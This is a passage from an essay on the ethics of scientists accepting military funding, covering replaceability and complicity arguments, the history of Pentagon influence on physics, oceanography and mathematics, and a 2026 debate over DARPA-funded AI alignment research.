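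Civilian applications are usually the most comfortable thing for a scientist to advocate, since doing so offends nobody and may bring in money for her field. Franck's committee hoped that the bomb factories would later provide power and radioactive materials. But it also saw that civilian uses could hinder efforts to prevent war. The simplest way to stop countries from building bombs was to ration uranium so tightly that none could separate enough of the explosive isotope, but this would have made nuclear power impossible too. If countries could mine as much uranium as they liked, inspectors would have to track every pound. Promoting nuclear power could therefore have made the bomb harder to control.

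Scientists sometimes try to encourage peaceful uses in their papers. Science for Peace describes a proposal by two physicists, Eric Fawcett and Peter Wills, who urged authors to add a note to every paper saying that "no agency should ever derive military benefit" from it. The note expresses only a wish, so an arms company could read the paper and ignore the note.

The researcher in the drone example who published her positioning code could do something more practical and show mountain rescue teams how to use it. The missile makers would still have the code, but she probably knows better than anyone what it can do, and a few days of her time might save somebody's life. That is a good reason to help the rescue teams, whether or not she has a duty to.

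## Does refusing matter if someone else will do the work?

A scientist who objects to a weapon can refuse to work on it, but the laboratory may hire somebody else. *Replaceability* is the degree to which someone else would do the same work if a researcher refused. In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams explored the problem through an imaginary chemist called George.

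George has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. Poor health limits the jobs he can do. His wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological warfare. George replies that he opposes such warfare. The older man isn't keen on it either, but points out that the laboratory will carry on without George. If George refuses, the job will go to a rival who has no scruples and will probably push the research faster. The older man is making the offer partly because this rival alarms him.

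A utilitarian, who judges acts by their effects on everyone's happiness, would tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams thought this answer was wrong.

### Integrity and the utilitarian reply

Williams traced the utilitarian answer to a doctrine he called negative responsibility, which holds that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. On this view, if George could have kept the rival out and didn't, he is responsible for the rival's extra zeal.

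Williams thought that each person has a special responsibility for his own actions. He connected this with integrity, by which he meant acting on the commitments a person has built his life around. George's opposition to chemical and biological warfare could be such a commitment. A utilitarian would have him drop it whenever other people's plans meant that doing so would lead to better results, so George's choice would in effect depend on his rival's ambitions. Williams called this "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity".

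Williams thought that integrity could sometimes be outweighed. In his companion example, a botanist called Jim comes across soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. Their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one himself. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right that Jim should shoot, although the answer was not obvious. Jim can save nineteen people who are in front of him and begging him to accept, whereas George can only slow some research. If George could keep his rival from inventing a much deadlier nerve gas, his case would look more like Jim's.

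Utilitarians can also try to justify George's refusal by counting the misery he would feel in the job. Williams gave this argument little weight, because a consistent utilitarian has to regard guilt about doing the best available thing as irrational. He also doubted that George's choice would set an example, since hardly anyone would hear about it.

A better utilitarian reply is that if George wants to abolish chemical and biological warfare, he should care how fast his rival works. Williams could answer that opposing something partly means not doing it oneself. That answer is convincing if George's commitment is never to make such weapons, but less so if he mainly cares about the people they might kill.

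The older chemist's plan might also fail in practice. George slows the research only if he works less hard than the rival would, but his employers will expect him to work hard. He might have to deceive them for years. If they dismissed him for being slow, the rival could get the job.

### How much harm a refusal prevents

Suppose a researcher's work would do harm H. If she refuses to do it, her employer finds a replacement with probability p, and the replacement is r times as productive and so does r times as much harm. The expected harm is then prH, so her refusal reduces the expected harm by H(1 − pr).

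Suppose H is 100 and p is 0.9. If the replacement is 80% as productive as she is (r = 0.8), her refusal prevents 28 units of harm. If the replacement is 20% more productive (r = 1.2), her refusal adds 8 units. Refusing makes no difference when r is about 1.11. In George's case, the older chemist is certain that the rival will take the job, so p is 1 and refusing increases the harm if the rival is even slightly more productive than George.

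A scientist who refuses to work on a weapon doesn't prevent all the deaths it would have caused, but 28% of a large harm is still a lot. Employers also tend to offer a job to the best candidate first, so the replacement will usually be somewhat worse at it. George's case is an exception, because the older chemist offered him the job partly to keep out someone more eager.

This calculation leaves out the delay in replacing George, the work his rival would otherwise have done, and what George does instead. If the laboratory takes a year to find someone, the delay could matter a great deal during a war or while governments are negotiating a ban, but much less in a programme that will run for decades. If George's rival leaves a vaccine laboratory, the world loses some vaccine research, but if he leaves another weapons laboratory, the harm he does in his new job partly replaces harm he would have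 done in the old one.

A refusal may also influence other people. Wiener published his letter partly for this reason, and Kuipers wants his refusal to be visible. If others follow, p falls for the next job. Mass pledges to refuse funds are meant to lower p for everyone at once. George's refusal would not lower p because it is private.

Grants work differently from jobs. If the topologist with the small Navy grant gives it back, the Navy may fund the next proposal on its list rather than look for another topologist. That proposal could be a study of sonar, so the effect of her refusal depends on a project she has probably never heard of. The researcher in the drone example, who chose the NSF over the Navy, may not have reduced the amount of military research at all, because an applicant who lost out on NSF funding as a result may have applied to the Navy instead.

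### Who is hard to replace

A few scientists have been very hard to replace. *Mathematics and War* (Booss-Bavnbek and Høyrup, 2003) gives two examples. John von Neumann promoted the American hydrogen bomb because he wanted the United States to be able to strike first. Lev Pontryagin gave up a very successful line of research in topology and created control theory, apparently to help the Soviet Union guide its missiles. In a chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), the philosopher Seumas Miller mentions the more recent case of Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for the nuclear company Urenco in the Netherlands and then largely established Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme.

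Booss-Bavnbek and Høyrup think that most mathematicians who refuse to cooperate with the military will have little effect. During the Second World War, large numbers of mathematicians proved unexpectedly good at solving engineering problems, often by combining methods from several branches of their subject. This versatility makes any one of them easier to replace. Booss-Bavnbek and Høyrup also see little point in abandoning a branch of mathematics because it seems corrupt.

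They think ordinary mathematicians still have choices to make. A teacher can find out how the military uses mathematics and tell her students, and someone who runs an institute can influence what it works on. The French mathematician Laurent Schwartz used his prestige to oppose his country's war in Algeria and the American war in Vietnam, although he saw no connection between his politics and his mathematics. A scientist who is easy to replace in research may have more influence through teaching, running an institute or public protest.

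A 2020 survey gives some idea of how many American AI specialists might have been willing to step in for a colleague who refused. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology asked 160 AI professionals how they felt about working on Pentagon-funded projects. According to Axios, 38% felt positive, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter felt negative. Some mentioned patriotism, but the biggest attraction was the chance to do cutting-edge research on complex problems. Humanitarian projects were the most popular.

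Suppose everyone who felt negative would have refused, and three other people could have done a job. If each had an independent one-in-four chance of refusing, the chance that all three would refuse was less than 2%. This estimate is rough, because colleagues influence each other, and a person who feels neutral about the Pentagon may still turn down a job in another city. The Pentagon would also have found it easier to fill a post in disaster relief than one in missile targeting. The survey is six years old and predates the war with Iran, so attitudes may well have changed.

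A determined minority can still matter if its members work for the same employer, because a company can replace one engineer much more easily than a quarter of its staff. Axios noted that by 2020, employees' objections had led some technology companies to pull back from defence projects.

### Complicity without making a difference

George could accept the older chemist's prediction and still think that he would share the guilt for the weapons if he took the job. The philosopher Christopher Kutz (2000) defends this view in *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of his book *Complicity*. His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which about 8,000 airmen took part. The firestorm would have happened even if any one of them had not flown. Kutz still holds each of them accountable, because each intentionally took part in the raid.

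Being accountable in this sense need not mean deserving punishment. In *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, Levine writes that the airmen might owe regret, remembrance, self-scrutiny and perhaps active support for peace with Germany after the war. An American who had stayed home in Iowa would not owe these things in the same way. There would be something morally wrong with an airman who said he didn't care, because he personally had not changed the number of dead.

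Kutz also gives the example of Miriam, a scientist with pacifist leanings who works in a university laboratory with Defense Department funding (described in Pauer-Studer, *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, 2018). The technology she studies is likely to end up in weapons. Miriam says that she only works in the lab. Kutz answers that her work there makes sense only as part of the larger project, so she shares the department's goal whether or not she admits it.

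Pauer-Studer thinks Kutz relies too much on psychology. Kutz claims that Miriam cannot sincerely separate her work from its purpose, but some people deceive themselves well enough to do this easily. Pauer-Studer would ask instead whether Miriam's description of her role is consistent with the rules and aims of her organisation. If the organisation exists to do something harmful, and her job depends on accepting its aims, she cannot coherently describe the job as harmless.

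Both arguments are stronger against George than against many people with military grants. A laboratory for chemical and biological warfare has an obvious purpose, and George would be its employee. The topologist works for a university, and her theorem can be understood without reference to the Navy's goals. She would try to prove the same theorem if the NSF funded her instead. Miriam's position is worse than the topologist's because she knows roughly what the military will do with her results.

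Philosophers disagree about whether someone can be complicit in a harm without helping to cause it. Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and causality*, argues that a person can take part in another's wrong only by causally contributing to it. Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, argues that an accomplice to a crime need not have causally contributed to it, as long as his help *could* have done so.

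Both give the same answer about George. If he takes the job and the army uses his results in a weapon that kills people, he has helped to cause their deaths, even if his rival's results would have killed just as many. Similarly, a man who kills someone with poisoned tea has still killed him even if a second poisoner was ready to do the same. Because George is replaceable, he would make little difference to the outcome, but he would still contribute to it. The disagreement matters more for Miriam if the weapon's designers never used her work.

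Complicity gives George a reason to refuse, but it doesn't tell us how strong that reason is compared with his children's welfare. Avoiding complicity could also conflict with preventing harm. If George could keep a much more dangerous person out of the laboratory, he might be right to take the job and accept his share of the guilt.

### Miller on collective responsibility

Miller reaches a similar conclusion by considering what people do together. Suppose five men each stab a sixth man once and he dies. No single wound was necessary or sufficient to kill him. Miller says each attacker is still fully responsible for the death, jointly with the others. None can excuse himself by saying that the other four would have killed the man without him.

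Miller holds the thousands of scientists who have worked on biological weapons jointly responsible for the weapons' existence, and at least indirectly implicated in their use. But he does not think everyone who contributes to a large project is as guilty as the five attackers. Someone who makes a tiny contribution alongside very many others, as scientists did in the Human Genome Project, may have only minimal responsibility for the result. Responsibility also diminishes if someone else later decides to misuse the work, and it may disappear if the misuse was improbable, far in the future and dependent on many other people's choices.

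On this view, George would bear a substantial share of responsibility for the laboratory's weapons, while the topologist would probably bear none for a missile built thirty years later with the help of her theorem. Miller also argues that scientists should not foreseeably give others the means to do great harm if those others would do it given the chance. Unlike Forge, he allows exceptions, such as supplying guns to the police.

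Miller's account of competition also helps explain why scientists so often hear that someone else will do the work. Suppose two biotechnology companies are each considering a dangerous experiment. The managers of each might prefer that nobody did it, but they expect a less scrupulous competitor to go ahead, so they go ahead themselves. Each company is right about the other, but only because both reasoned the same way. The same thing can happen to university teams, which compete for status and scarce funding, and to governments, which compete for military and economic advantage.

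One company's refusal would not solve this problem, but a rule binding both companies might. Miller suggests several measures, including licences for certain techniques and limits on who can handle dangerous germs. He doubts that national governments would regulate strictly enough by themselves, because they are competing too.

Hans-Jörg Ehni, an ethicist at the University of Tübingen, also wants institutions to take more responsibility. He regards scientists' duties concerning dual use as "imperfect" in Kant's sense, meaning that people have some latitude in how and when to fulfil them. He thinks the scientific community should relieve individuals of these duties as far as possible. This would be fairer to someone like George, who has no job, poor health and a family to support, and for whom refusing means serious hardship.

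### Other excuses

In *Ethics and Military Research*, Jesper Ryberg (2003) examined several arguments that scientists have little or no responsibility for how others use their work, and found none of them convincing. But he also found the links between the use of research and scientists' responsibility complex, according to Hollander's *Military & Defense Research Subject Aid* (2017).

Scientists often excuse themselves by saying they don't know how their work will be used. Booss-Bavnbek and Høyrup quote the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who said, "I prove theorems, they are published", and that he didn't know what happened to them afterwards. That is a fair description of much of pure mathematics, but Booss-Bavnbek and Høyrup also describe how military research institutes can use such ignorance. A core group of mathematicians knows the military's problems and translates some of them into mathematics.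 Other well-connected mathematicians divide these into smaller questions and pass them to colleagues, who may find them interesting without knowing where they came from. The answers then go back along the same chain.

A mathematician at the far end of that chain has a much better excuse than Miriam, at least until the mathematician has reason to ask who wanted the answer. A scientist who says someone else would do the work cannot also plead ignorance, because she is admitting she knows what the work is for.

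### The AICRAFT dispute

In March 2026, AE Studio, an American software company, invited AI alignment researchers to apply to AICRAFT, a DARPA-funded scheme. Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. The company planned to choose six researchers and give each a team of engineers for two weeks to test an idea. Each researcher would receive $1,000 for about four hours of their time, and the most promising projects might continue for another three months. AE Studio hoped success would encourage the government to invest far more in alignment.

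People argued online about the announcement. One strongly antiwar critic said militaries were effectively the worst source of AI misuse and of deliberately dangerous AI. The critic compared the invitation to an oil company recruiting for cleaner drilling at an environmental conference. On this view, aligning a military system only lets its owners make it more dangerous. The critic also thought it wrong to advertise the scheme without mentioning what the United States was doing in Iran and Venezuela.

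Defenders replied that AICRAFT was basic research (6.1), so objecting to it made sense only for someone who wanted to stop all basic research on alignment. They also said that the Pentagon would build AI systems whether or not alignment researchers helped, and that the systems would be less safe without their help. They argued that the military had the money to solve the problem and a strong incentive to do so, because it could not rely on a system that behaved unpredictably. One defender accused the critic of caring more about clean hands than about preventing a catastrophe.

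This argument differs from the older chemist's, which was that the laboratory could easily replace George. The defenders of AICRAFT assumed that the Pentagon could easily find people to *build* AI but not people to make it safe. That is plausible, since far more people can build AI systems than specialise in alignment. If the safety work does an amount of good B, a researcher who refuses loses B(1 − pr) of it, so the loss is greatest when she is hard to replace. AE Studio was also looking for ideas that nobody would otherwise test, and if it found any, refusing would leave them untested.

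It is less clear that the work would do good if the military used it. Alignment could prevent accidents, such as a system attacking the wrong target because it misunderstood an order. It would not stop a commander from giving a bad order, and it could make the system more likely to carry it out. The defenders mainly worried about accidents and the critic about misuse, so both could be right.

Greater safety might also lead to greater use. Suppose an army uses a system 100 times and it makes a serious mistake in 10% of cases. If researchers halve the error rate and the army then uses the system 300 times, mistakes rise from 10 to 15. This could still be an improvement if people would otherwise have made more mistakes in the 200 extra cases. The defenders' claim that abstaining makes military AI less safe therefore depends on both who does the research and how armies respond to better technology.

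The critic's case also has a gap. If an alignment researcher refuses DARPA's money, finds a charity to pay for the same experiment and publishes the result, the Pentagon can still use it. Refusing the money keeps the result from the military only if the experiment never happens, in which case civilian developers don't get it either. One participant in the discussion asked who would own the code and data from AICRAFT, and what hurdles a researcher would face before publishing. The answers matter a great deal to the defenders' argument, because the results could make civilian AI safer as well if everyone can use them. If only the Pentagon can, a researcher has to trust it with them.

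## Does military funding change what researchers study?

People defended AICRAFT as basic research, and scientists with military grants often defend themselves the same way. They may mean that their results have no particular connection with weapons, or that they chose the problem themselves and would have studied it whoever paid. Both claims can be true of one topologist and still mislead people about her field, if military money helps determine which topologists get to do research.

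Researchers can easily misjudge whether their work is useful for weapons. *Militarised technology* (Martin, 2001) quotes a scientist whose doctorate was on the theory of dense plasma, the hot ionised gas at the centre of stars. One of his examiners told him that colleagues at Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, found the thesis very useful. He had considered that possibility and dismissed it, because his calculations held only for systems in equilibrium, and an exploding hydrogen bomb is not. But the weapons scientists needed simple cases with known answers to check their computer programs, and they were using his results before he had published them. Astrophysicists took three or four years to adopt the correction to models of the Sun that he had hoped people would use.

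Livermore could have used the thesis no matter who had paid for it, so the story is a reason to be wary of the word "basic" rather than of military money. We can find out whether the money changes what scientists study by looking at what the military asks for and what happened to fields that depended on its funding.

### What the Pentagon asks for

Widder and colleagues started with 46,175 calls for research proposals from the US government's grants website. They kept the 9,292 from the Pentagon, and then only the PDF files, since the other formats mostly held budgets, instructions and templates. That left 7,187 documents, dated from late 2007 to late 2023.

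They used software to decide which calls to read closely. They searched the text by keyword, date and agency in a database. A program grouped calls whose titles differed by only a few characters, often just the year, which revealed programmes that the Pentagon repeats. They also sorted passages into 40 themes using a topic model, a statistical method that finds words that tend to occur together. They then followed three programmes that the Pentagon classes as basic research: the Vannevar Bush fellowship, a scheme for university teams called MURI, and Minerva, which pays for social science. Separately, they read a selection from 101 DARPA documents that mentioned AI.

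Several of the "basic research" funding calls list battlefield uses. In a call to historically Black colleges, the Army Research Office suggested that research on lidar, which measures distances with laser light, could support "field artillery targeting". Another call offered basic research money for an "Internet of Battlefield Things", with a route to applied research funding. In 2016 the neuroscience topic of the Vannevar Bush fellowship included devices connecting brains to machines to help people recover from brain injuries. In later years officials wanted such devices to connect soldiers with AI systems instead. A neuroscientist who hoped to help patients could still apply, but would have had to work harder to justify the funding to the Pentagon.

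Widder and colleagues also describe a pattern they call "one small problem", in which a call praises a method, then names a weakness that more research might fix, often one that matters in military conditions. A 2011 call praised game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, but complained that it described "emotionless geniuses" rather than average people. A 2021 call praised reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, for its success at chess and Go, but questioned whether it would work on practical problems. It predicted that autonomous systems would carry out many cyber security tasks within ten years, but admitted that key technical assumptions often fail in the real world. Only three years earlier, officials had written of the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, and some calls had forbidden applicants to use it.

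The Pentagon praises earlier results and then asks for work on their shortcomings, which Widder and colleagues think allows it to justify its past spending while directing new research towards war. But this pattern is normal in grant-making. A cancer charity might also praise a drug and then ask for research on its side effects. The choice of problem makes the Pentagon's calls military. The Pentagon also followed academic fashion, asking for particular AI techniques soon after they had become prominent in universities. The researchers therefore describe the relationship as "mutual enlistment", in which scientists supply the methods and the promises and the military supplies the uses.

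This study has large gaps as evidence about research itself. A call shows what an agency hoped to buy, not which proposals it funded or what the winners then did. A theorist might mention artillery in one sentence of her proposal, then spend three years on the theorem she had always meant to prove. Widder and colleagues acknowledge that studying the contracts could deepen the work. They chose documents by their own judgment and didn't count how many basic research calls mention combat, so their examples show that such calls exist but not how common they are. They also openly criticize American militarism, although military money pays for part of Gururaja's other work.

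*The Social Responsibility of Game AI* counted 28 papers with military funding or military authors in five years of two conferences, 15 of them in the most recent year. It called this a probable underestimate because most papers at the conferences did not state who funded them. Better data would be hard to get for the same reason.

### Forman and Kevles on American physics

In a 1987 article, the historian Paul Forman examined what happened to a whole field, American physics, after 1940. Kaiser (2020), a historian of physics at MIT, went through Forman's figures in a lecture. American spending on basic physics research grew 25-fold in about fifteen years, starting just before the Second World War. Defence agencies supplied 96% of the money for such research in universities in 1949 and 98% in 1954, even though Congress had created the civilian National Science Foundation in between. Forman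 counted the nominally civilian Atomic Energy Commission as a defence agency because it ran the nuclear weapons complex.

Forman concluded that military money had changed the character of physics. According to *La Vie des idées* (2022), he thought physicists had set out to understand the laws of nature and ended up pursuing technical feats and gadgets. Stuart Leslie reached a similar conclusion about other disciplines as well in his 1993 book on MIT and Stanford. *Science policy and the Cold War* (2017) reports that he thought the military had "set the paradigm for postwar American science" in many of them.

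Daniel Kevles argued in a 1990 reply to Forman that physicists had kept control of their intellectual programme, and that there was no purer physics from which the military could have diverted them. A working-paper version, *Cold war and hot physics*, describes a field that flourished and diversified under defence patronage. Quantum electronics and microelectronics grew, and the armed forces could use both directly, but high-energy particle physics grew too. The Atomic Energy Commission paid for huge accelerators, and physicists used them to discover new particles so quickly that they joked about finding one every month, though most of these particles had no likely use in weapons.

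Kevles was right that physics has no natural course that it would follow without funding. Before the war, it depended on universities, foundations and companies, which had their own preferences. But Forman's argument still holds if another funder with the same money would have paid for different research. Martin thinks that solar physics, for example, would have received more attention without the military and commercial interest in nuclear technology.

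The early work that led to the laser shows why the dispute is hard to settle. Around 1950 physicists wanted to generate microwaves with wavelengths of a few millimetres, which would help them study molecules. *Amazing Light*, in Invention & Technology, explains that the military wanted the same waves because shorter wavelengths would allow smaller radar sets for tanks, submarines and missiles. Charles Townes, a physicist at Columbia University, worked on the problem and went on to invent the maser, the laser's predecessor. Townes could truthfully say that he was pursuing his own scientific interests, even though the military was paying for work it wanted.

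A funder can change what a field studies without any researcher switching topics. Suppose 50 physicists want to study solids and 50 want to study stars, and the military funds 40 of the first group and 10 of the second. All 50 grant-holders chose their own problems, yet 80% of the funded research is about solids. Most of the students supported by these grants will also learn about solids, and some of them will later become professors.

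Military funding may have changed what physicists studied in the United States. By the mid-1960s, three-quarters of new physics PhDs had specialised in nuclear or solid-state physics, the best-funded areas (Rohde, 2026, *What happens when universities partner with weapons labs?*). Some physicists dismissed speculative work on cosmology and quantum theory as not "real physics". The PhD figures don't prove that the military caused the shift, because the transistor had also made industry interested in solid-state physics. Some physicists also did both kinds of work. The American physicist Marlan Scully worked on military devices and the foundations of quantum theory at the same time, and each helped the other.

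### The Navy and the deep ocean

In *Science on a Mission* (2021), the historian of science Naomi Oreskes asked whether the US Navy's money had affected the content of oceanography. Watkins and Ohnesorge report in their review of the book, also titled *Science on a Mission*, that her short answer was "yes".

Before the Navy became interested, oceanographers could barely afford to go to sea. In 1940 the director of the Scripps Institution in California begged his scientists not to stay out a day longer than planned. After the war, the Navy needed to know how sound travels through deep water and what the seabed looks like, so it could hide its own submarines and find Soviet ones. It paid for ships, instruments and long-term careers, as well as *Alvin*, a small submarine that carries scientists to the seabed. In 1966 *Alvin* helped find a hydrogen bomb that the Air Force had lost off the coast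 of Spain. In 1977 scientists used it to discover hot springs on the ocean floor, where communities of animals live without sunlight.

But the Navy also kept many measurements secret. Precise maps of the seabed would have helped Soviet submarines, so the geologists Bruce Heezen and Marie Tharp published sketches of the underwater landscape instead of maps with exact depths. Oreskes devotes a chapter to how secrecy hampered Harry Hess, who proposed that new seabed forms at underwater ridges and spreads outwards. The publisher's summary of her book, reproduced by the bookseller NHBS, says that naval money created important knowledge but also "consequential domains of ignorance".

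This is firmer evidence than Forman had, because scientists had the measurements and could not publish them. It is harder to judge the research that nobody did, because that requires guessing what would have happened without military funding. A generous civilian agency might have paid for more work on marine life and climate, but the realistic alternative in 1950 may have been a few poor institutions with hardly any ships.

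According to Lampoon's *Post World War II oceanography*, Oreskes also thinks many sciences are "alloys" of basic and applied work, rather than strictly one or the other. An oceanographer who worked out how deep water circulates was both answering an old scientific question and helping submarine crews. If Oreskes is right, he could truthfully call his research basic, but that would not show it was unrelated to war.

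### The Mansfield Amendment

In 1969 Congress barred the Pentagon from funding any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the Senate, proposed the rule as an amendment to that year's defence bill because he thought civilian agencies should pay for research that the armed forces did not need. The following year Congress relaxed the rule, so that the secretary of defense only had to see a potential relationship.

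The Pentagon reviewed its projects and ended relatively few. The NSF took over some others, including a group of university laboratories for materials research that DARPA had founded. The amendment had a larger effect on how officials and scientists behaved afterwards. DARPA had given AI laboratories long grants with few conditions, and in the 1970s it moved towards projects with definite military goals. The amendment was one reason for this, along with tighter budgets and disappointing results. Widder and colleagues cite research on a similar later change, when the Pentagon replaced long-term funding for language technology with contests on standard tests, which changed how the whole field worked.

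Mansfield had wanted to separate basic research from the military, but scientists who kept their Pentagon funding now had more reason to make their work serve military needs, or at least to describe it that way. Cutting military funding also did not automatically increase civilian funding, which Congress had to approve separately.

The amendment also makes it harder to believe that the military funded basic research without expecting to use it. In 1963 the mathematician Saunders Mac Lane thanked the Air Force's research office for its "lively understanding of basic science", which could suggest that the Air Force valued the research for its own sake. After 1969 an official had to be ready to connect each project with a military function, however loosely, so somebody at the Pentagon expected the work to be useful. That doesn't show that the scientist's work changed, since the official could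 write the justification after the scientist had chosen the topic.

### Michigan and Los Alamos

In 2024 the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs and maintains nuclear weapons, announced a $1.25 billion computing centre, planned for Ypsilanti Township, near the university. Los Alamos belongs to the Department of Energy and most of the money would come through the university, so this isn't strictly military funding, but it raises the same question of how a weapons agency affects research near it. Rohde, a historian at Michigan, published a critical analysis in August 2026.

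Los Alamos would get 85% of the floor space and pay $300 million. The university would get 15% and have to find $850 million, partly through outside financing. The state of Michigan has granted $100 million. Los Alamos has confirmed that it will use its part mostly for research on the nuclear stockpile, and university officials admit that they will probably not know what happens there.

University officials reply that the centre will do research and will not make weapons. They say that their own researchers' work will be separate from the nuclear studies, that Michigan's present computers are too limited, and that the new ones could improve brain cancer surgery, speed up the search for drugs and help predict extreme weather. In a July 2026 letter to Congresswoman Debbie Dingell, leaders of the two institutions complained that critics were "flooding local conversations with sensational claims"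 about nuclear weapons.

Rohde replies that the separation will not last, and that neither side really wants it to. The university has already hired Los Alamos scientists as joint faculty. A deputy director of the laboratory described a "loop" in which national security money would fund basic science, and the results would be used in nuclear weapons work that feeds the loop again. Los Alamos also funded an earlier $15 million project at Michigan on turbulent plasma, which matters for fusion energy, the origin of stars and modelling nuclear weapons.

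Her main evidence comes from earlier military funding at the University of Michigan. From 1946 the university ran the Willow Run Laboratories, a largely classified centre for military research about fifteen miles from its campus. In the 1950s a committee of its scientists and engineers could not agree on any basic justification for running the laboratories, but thought the money too good to give up. To bring the laboratories closer to the university, it set aside $250,000 from a contract on battlefield surveillance for "basic research in fields having possible applications to combat surveillance". Physicists and engineers applied, but so did psychologists, who presented their studies of stress and group problem-solving as research on surveillance crews, and philosophers, who adapted their theories of logic. Defence officials called this "painting projects blue".

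The phrase could mean that researchers changed their work or only how they described it. If a psychologist ran the same experiment and only described it differently, the military got little for its money. Rohde thinks more than the descriptions changed, and she says the philosophers reworked the theories themselves. Her account leaves open how much the theories changed. But a researcher who has promised results about surveillance may have to produce some, particularly if she wants the grant renewed.

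Willow Run also had trouble delivering civilian benefits. Its scientists developed sensors that could have detected diseased corn, oil spills and deforestation, but their military sponsors stopped them from sharing the technology with environmental scientists at the university. This is the strongest part of Rohde's case, because Michigan is again promising civilian benefits from a centre where most of the work will probably be secret. The university could reply that its researchers will have their own computers this time, and will not need permission to publish what they do on them.

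Her prediction that the partnership will pull Michigan's computing research towards nuclear questions is less certain. It depends on who allocates the university's share of the centre and whether researchers can get computer time elsewhere. Rohde points out that the cuts to the NSF and NIH make it harder for them to turn down what is on offer. She exaggerates when she says that the university's support for Los Alamos would "dwarf" its investment in all its other research. Michigan spent $699 million of its own money on research in 2025 alone, whereas the $850 million is the cost of a building and computers that should last for years.

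She offers the Phoenix Project as a better model. Michigan founded it in 1948 as a memorial to its war dead, to study peaceful uses of nuclear physics with private money and no secrecy. One of its successes, Physics Today notes, was Donald Glaser's invention of the bubble chamber, which makes particle tracks visible and won him a Nobel Prize. The project had raised over $7.4 million by 1955, while Willow Run's surveillance contract was worth $9 million in 1959 alone. The Phoenix Project showed that nuclear physicists could do excellent work without the military, but there was never enough private money to employ all of them.

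### What civilians gained

The internet is the usual example of a civilian benefit from military research. It grew out of a network that DARPA built to connect research computers. DARPA also gave early support to Moderna, which later made one of the main COVID-19 vaccines. Martin accepts that military research sometimes has civilian benefits but thinks these cases are exceptions. He notes that the Pentagon's heavy spending on electronics after the Second World War led to few civilian products.

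Examples on either side can't show what usually happens. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) examined how changes in government funding affected private companies' research spending on average. It used data on industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on firms in France.

A simple comparison could be misleading, because a government may give money to industries that are already growing. The economists therefore looked at the changes in each industry's defence research that they could predict from changes in overall military research spending. A country that feels threatened might spend more on defence, which gives its aircraft industry more research money than its food industry, whatever the commercial prospects of either. If private aircraft research then rises, the government's money is a likely cause.

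In a 2025 study in *The Review of Economics and Statistics*, Moretti and colleagues found that when government funding for an industry's research rose by 10%, companies increased their own research spending by 5% to 6%. For example, if a government paid for $100 million of an industry's research and companies paid for $400 million, an extra $10 million from the government would lead companies to add $20 million to $24 million. Private research also rose in the same industry in other countries, and the additional research made industries more productive.

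This is good evidence against the claim that military research simply takes scientists and money away from civilian industry. But the study compares more defence research with less, so it doesn't show whether spending the same $10 million on civilian research, such as clean energy, would have done better or worse. It also measures the productivity of companies, which would not reflect a ten-year delay in developing a theory of the ocean.

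The results even give Forman some support. If private research rises in the industries that the military chooses, military decisions influence what companies study with their own money, including companies abroad. Economists may call this a spillover, but it could be the same change that critics call distortion.

### "It's just math"

Mathematicians seem to have the best claim that their work is too abstract for the military to influence. In December 2020 they argued about this on a blog for category theorists, who study the structures that different parts of mathematics share. Leinster had posted an article there in which Master argued that no mathematics is too abstract to be useful, and that the Pentagon's real aim was access to the mathematical community.

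Steve Huntsman, a mathematician who worked for a defence contractor, called the article ridiculous and naive. He said that category theory was too abstract to be useful until people like him put considerable effort into making it useful. He also said he had sat in closed funding meetings and seen no plot to seduce anyone. Leinster asked why, in that case, the Pentagon paid for mathematics. Huntsman answered that it invested in particular fields for the medium to long term, and in mathematics generally because "a rising tide lifts all boats". He said that officials sometimes ran a parallel effort to find uses for the results, and that very rarely this produced something the military used.

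That is an honest description of long-term investment, but it undermines the defence that the work is useless. The Pentagon doesn't need most of the theorems it funds to prove useful. John Baez quoted a 2017 Army call for basic research that described homotopy type theory as "of significant interest in military applications". The theory is a new foundation for mathematics that makes it easier for computers to check proofs. In 2014 the Air Force gave a team led from Carnegie Mellon $7.5 million to work on it, with much of the money for students, young researchers and meetings. Even if the grant changed no theorems, it probably led more people to learn homotopy type theory instead of something else.

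Two members of that team defended the funding without claiming their work was useless. Steve Awodey, who led the team, said mathematics was worth doing for its own sake and mathematicians should take money wherever they could get it, since a good theorem would outlast current politics. Michael Shulman was proud of the military's support and happy if his work helped, because he thought the American military was one of the greatest forces for good in the world.

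Shulman's defence is harder to undermine than Awodey's. It doesn't depend on whether the research is basic or whether the Air Force influenced it, so discoveries about grant calls or hidden uses wouldn't weaken it. It depends only on his being right about the military. Awodey's argument holds as long as the theorem matters most, and it would justify taking money from almost anyone. Another participant asked whether mathematicians who thought their work was harmless would present it at a conference sponsored by the North Korean military.

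Baez's experience shows how a project can change after a mathematician joins it. The DARPA programme he eventually left began with a problem about rescuing sailors who had fallen overboard in a yacht race, which was one reason he joined. The problem later became "combat search and rescue", and one of his students pulled out because he was uncomfortable working for the military. Yet the work had led them to new mathematics, which they published and anyone can use.

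Military connections can also lead a mathematician to more peaceful work. *Lawvere's Work on Arms Control* (Baez, 2025) recounts how William Lawvere, one of the most important category theorists, did classified work on arms control in the 1960s while writing his thesis.

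## What scientists' campaigns for peaceful uses achieved

William Lawvere did his arms control work in secret, so few people can say what difference it made. Other scientists campaigned in public or lobbied officials. Between 1945 and the end of the Cold War, they tried to put atomic energy under civilian control, keep nuclear weapons away from the West German army, abolish biological weapons and stop an American missile shield. Each time they got at least part of what they wanted, but governments usually had other reasons for their decisions.

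### Civilian control of atomic energy

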